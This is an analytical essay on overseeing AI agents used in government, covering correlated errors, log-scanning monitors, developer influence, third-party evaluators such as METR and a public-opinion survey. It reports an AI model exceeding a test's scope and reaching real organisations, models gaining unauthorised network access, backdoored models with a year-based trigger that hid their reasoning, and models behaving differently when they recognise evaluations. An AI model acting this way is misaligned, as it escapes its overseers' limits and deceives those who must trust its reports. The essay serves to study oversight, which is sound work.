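In the standard delegation model, a legislature's loss from delegating is the square of the agent's bias. Suppose the legislature would lose 3 on average by deciding alone and 1 by delegating to an official with a known bias of 1. An AI system has a 98% chance of being unbiased and a 2% chance of having a bias of 10, so its expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2. The official is therefore the better choice, even though the system would probably cause a smaller loss. If tests could reduce the chance of the large bias to below 1%, the legislature should choose the system.

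Copies of an AI system may all make the same mistake, whereas officials make different ones. Suppose any reader has a 5% chance of misreading a new benefit rule. If 100 caseworkers read it independently, about five will get it wrong, and the differences between their decisions may alert a supervisor. If 100 offices all use one model that always reads the rule the same way, there is a 95% chance that none of them gets it wrong and a 5% chance that they all do, which leaves no differences to notice. A second caseworker who checks the first one's reading reduces the chance of an undetected error to 0.25%, but a second copy of the model leaves it at 5%.

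In practice, copies of the same model do not always behave identically. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

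No researcher could put an official through the same decision 43 times, so an overseer gains from being able to test AI agents repeatedly. But a few clean results prove little. At the rate the institute observed, a single run would have shown no problem about four times out of five, and a set of ten runs would have shown none about one time in ten.

**Patrols.** AI systems can leave detailed logs that other systems can read, so patrols take much less effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 logs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

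The scan missed a set of logs that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering files for METR. It then searched about 481 million logs for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found nothing else as serious. Reading the flagged logs alone, at five minutes each, would have taken a person more than 750,000 hours.

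The fourth incident came to light because an outside monitor was due to see the files, although METR did not discover it. This benefit of monitoring would not appear in a count of the problems that monitors find. However, the wider search used Claude to check the behaviour of Claude models, so a shared blind spot could have gone undetected. The problem it was meant to find was also fairly easy to recognise. A misjudgement of the evidence on soot leaves no sign as clear as an internet address, so a complete log would help only an overseer who could judge the science.

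**Alarms and rival experts.** A person who loses a benefit may not know that an AI system influenced the decision, which makes it harder to complain about the system. Staff who would once have noticed a pattern of bad decisions may no longer handle the cases. Congress's own experts could also become a weaker check. If an agency and GAO consult the same model and it makes the same mistake for both, GAO's estimate will appear to confirm the agency's.

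### Two opposite fears

Some writers worry that nobody will be able to check AI agents. Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which methods the agent may use, when it must ask permission or whether it may pass work to other agents.

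Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long dealt with such questions of authority, loyalty and delegation. Kolt uses it to identify what a principal should be able to expect from an AI agent, but thinks governing AI agents will also require new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on who is liable for harm.

Other scholars fear that AI agents will be too obedient. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda, argues that AI will by default strengthen the president at the expense of Congress and the courts. Human officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order, because of their own convictions or because a later administration might prosecute them. They also leak, which is how the public learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. Developers would probably design the executive branch's AI systems to obey orders and keep secrets.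 The systems could also act too quickly for a court to intervene.

The argument fits the formal models well. In Jo's model, career staff can keep a gap between policy and what their boss wants, which a perfectly obedient subordinate would remove. If the president's ideal point is the furthest from Congress's, as in the earlier gridlock example, perfect obedience to the president produces more drift for Congress.

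There are early signs that the executive branch is using AI for this kind of control. FedScoop reports that the Department of Health and Human Services has two AI tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes. Eric Ueland, the OMB official whom Trump later nominated to lead GAO, suggested using AI to check that agencies' work is consistent with "presidential intent". In these examples, AI serves as the president's monitor and the agents are still human. The inventory shows that the tools exist, but not whether they changed any decisions.

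Training a system to obey more reliably reduces the first danger but increases the second. The Lawfare scholars ask whether designers could build in duties to the other branches, for instance by making systems comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress. It is still unclear whether such duties would work and what Congress could require when agencies buy AI.

It may be easier to find out whom an AI system obeys than whom the Federal Trade Commission obeyed. An evaluator could give copies of a system the same 1,000 grant applications under invented instructions from two presidents, one who supports the grant programme and one who opposes it. The statute would settle half the cases and leave the rest to the system's discretion.

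| What guides the system | Cases the statute settles | Cases where the statute leaves a choice |
|---|---|---|
| The law first, then the president | Awards stay the same | Awards change |
| The president alone | Awards change | Awards change |
| Fixed preferences from training | Awards stay the same | Awards stay the same |

This experiment on policy drift would be hard to run on a national agency. Its main weakness is that the AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in real work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists this among its limitations and acknowledges that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

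### The developer as an extra principal

When an agency buys an AI system, the company that trained it has already shaped its behaviour and may be able to change that behaviour later. *New development* (2026), an article in *Public Money and Management*, identifies three relationships in which drift can arise: between a user and an AI agent, between a senior official and a junior one who uses AI, and between a government and its supplier. An AI system's error could therefore come from the user, the junior official or the supplier, and the final decision may not show which.

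A supplier could also give a model a hidden loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the trigger failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, auditors looked for a goal researchers had planted in a model. Those with access to the model's internal parameters and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

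These experiments show that AI systems can have hidden objectives and that the auditor's access matters a great deal, but they do not show that any system in government use has such objectives.

The Foundation argues that the executive branch has good reason to check AI models for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but not for loyalty to itself. All the official bodies able to evaluate the most advanced models belong to the executive branch, which also buys the developers' products and controls export licences for the chips they use. A developer might therefore make its models favour the president without being asked. This applies the logic of congressional dominance to companies, and such favouritism would be just as hard to prove because there would be no order to find.

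The Foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, possibly within GAO. An outside evaluator would remove the conflict of interest, but GAO is losing staff, and Congress might not be reassured by a comptroller general who came straight from OMB. The Foundation also suggests that independent researchers start testing now, using the commercial models that congressional offices already use.

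A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has made the developer's role a legal question. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2 to 1 on September 25, 2026. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. According to a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

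The government was in effect objecting to a second principal. An agency can gain freedom when its principals disagree, but there is little reason to expect an AI system to exploit such a disagreement. The outcome is more likely to depend on whether the developer or the government can change the system last. The appeals court's reasoning concerns what a developer could do, and is not evidence that Anthropic secretly altered a model. The Lawfare scholars, by contrast, count government attempts to make AI companies remove safeguards among the current strains on the separation of powers. In their view, a developer's restrictions could replace some of the resistance that human officials now provide.

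### Do people feel that they are losing control?

Wuttke and colleagues tested how the public reacts to such delegation in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail decisions. The researchers randomly varied whether each description involved human officials, a beneficial AI system, or the same system with a warning. The three warnings were about the government becoming dependent on AI, decisions that people could not effectively challenge, and decisions that were hard to scrutinise.

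| Description | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 4.50 |
| AI with a warning about dependency | 5.43 |
| AI with a warning about challenging decisions | 5.36 |
| AI with a warning about scrutiny | 5.43 |

The description of AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though it also increased the sense of lost control. All three warnings reduced trust below its level with human officials. The share of participants who scored above the midpoint for lost control rose from 45.4% with human officials to 81.6% with the warning about dependency.

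Wuttke and colleagues conclude that AI in government could suffer "failure by success", in which early gains encourage wider use until people become aware of the risks and withdraw their support. Because the descriptions were randomly assigned, they clearly caused the differences. But the description of human officials included no warning about faults such as slow appeals or unexplained decisions, so part of the effect may come from reading any criticism of government. One of the two questions about trust also asked whether government makes "quick and good decisions", so a description of faster services would likely raise the score.

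The experiment measured how people felt immediately after reading about imaginary systems, which may differ from how they would react to using a real one for years. It also cannot show whether anybody has lost control, because a government could reassure the public about a system nobody can check or alarm people about one it supervises closely.

### Monitors inside the laboratories

Developers hold most of the information about what their models can do, so outside monitors depend on them for access. Developers also disclose some information on their own, as Anthropic did in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It also disclosed a gap in one of its automated filters that had gone unnoticed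 for eleven months.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment estimate on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The problem is again observational equivalence, since the absence of a catastrophe does not show whether a model is unable to cause one or would never choose to.

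Weak capabilities will not provide this reassurance for long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

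METR did these reviews under different terms:

| Review | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 20 | The internal version of the *Risk Report* | Veto publication or redact any part | Nothing |
| Automated research, November 5 | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Details that METR describes where they mattered |
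| Pace of AI research, November 5 | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed. A lack of redactions is therefore weak evidence of openness, because a monitor who sees less information also has less to reveal. For the November reviews, METR could at least disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This tells readers that evidence is missing, although they cannot judge it for themselves. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

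For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside those companies. Comparing companies can help an overseer tell whether one developer's results are unusual, much as the rulers Weber described used rival experts to check one another.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements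 with four outside assessors. It too can redact confidential information, and can also request a delay in publication.

Critics doubt that this amounts to real oversight. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR acknowledges the social ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its government supervisors.

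The objection about authority is the strongest. METR's published criticisms suggest that social ties have not silenced it, though outsiders cannot know what it might have said if those ties were weaker. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but it chose its own monitor and helped set the terms, much as Gujarat's industrial plants originally chose their own auditors.

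Outside monitors without formal powers seem able to influence what a developer tells the public. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and the second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Persuading a developer to delay a profitable model would be much harder.
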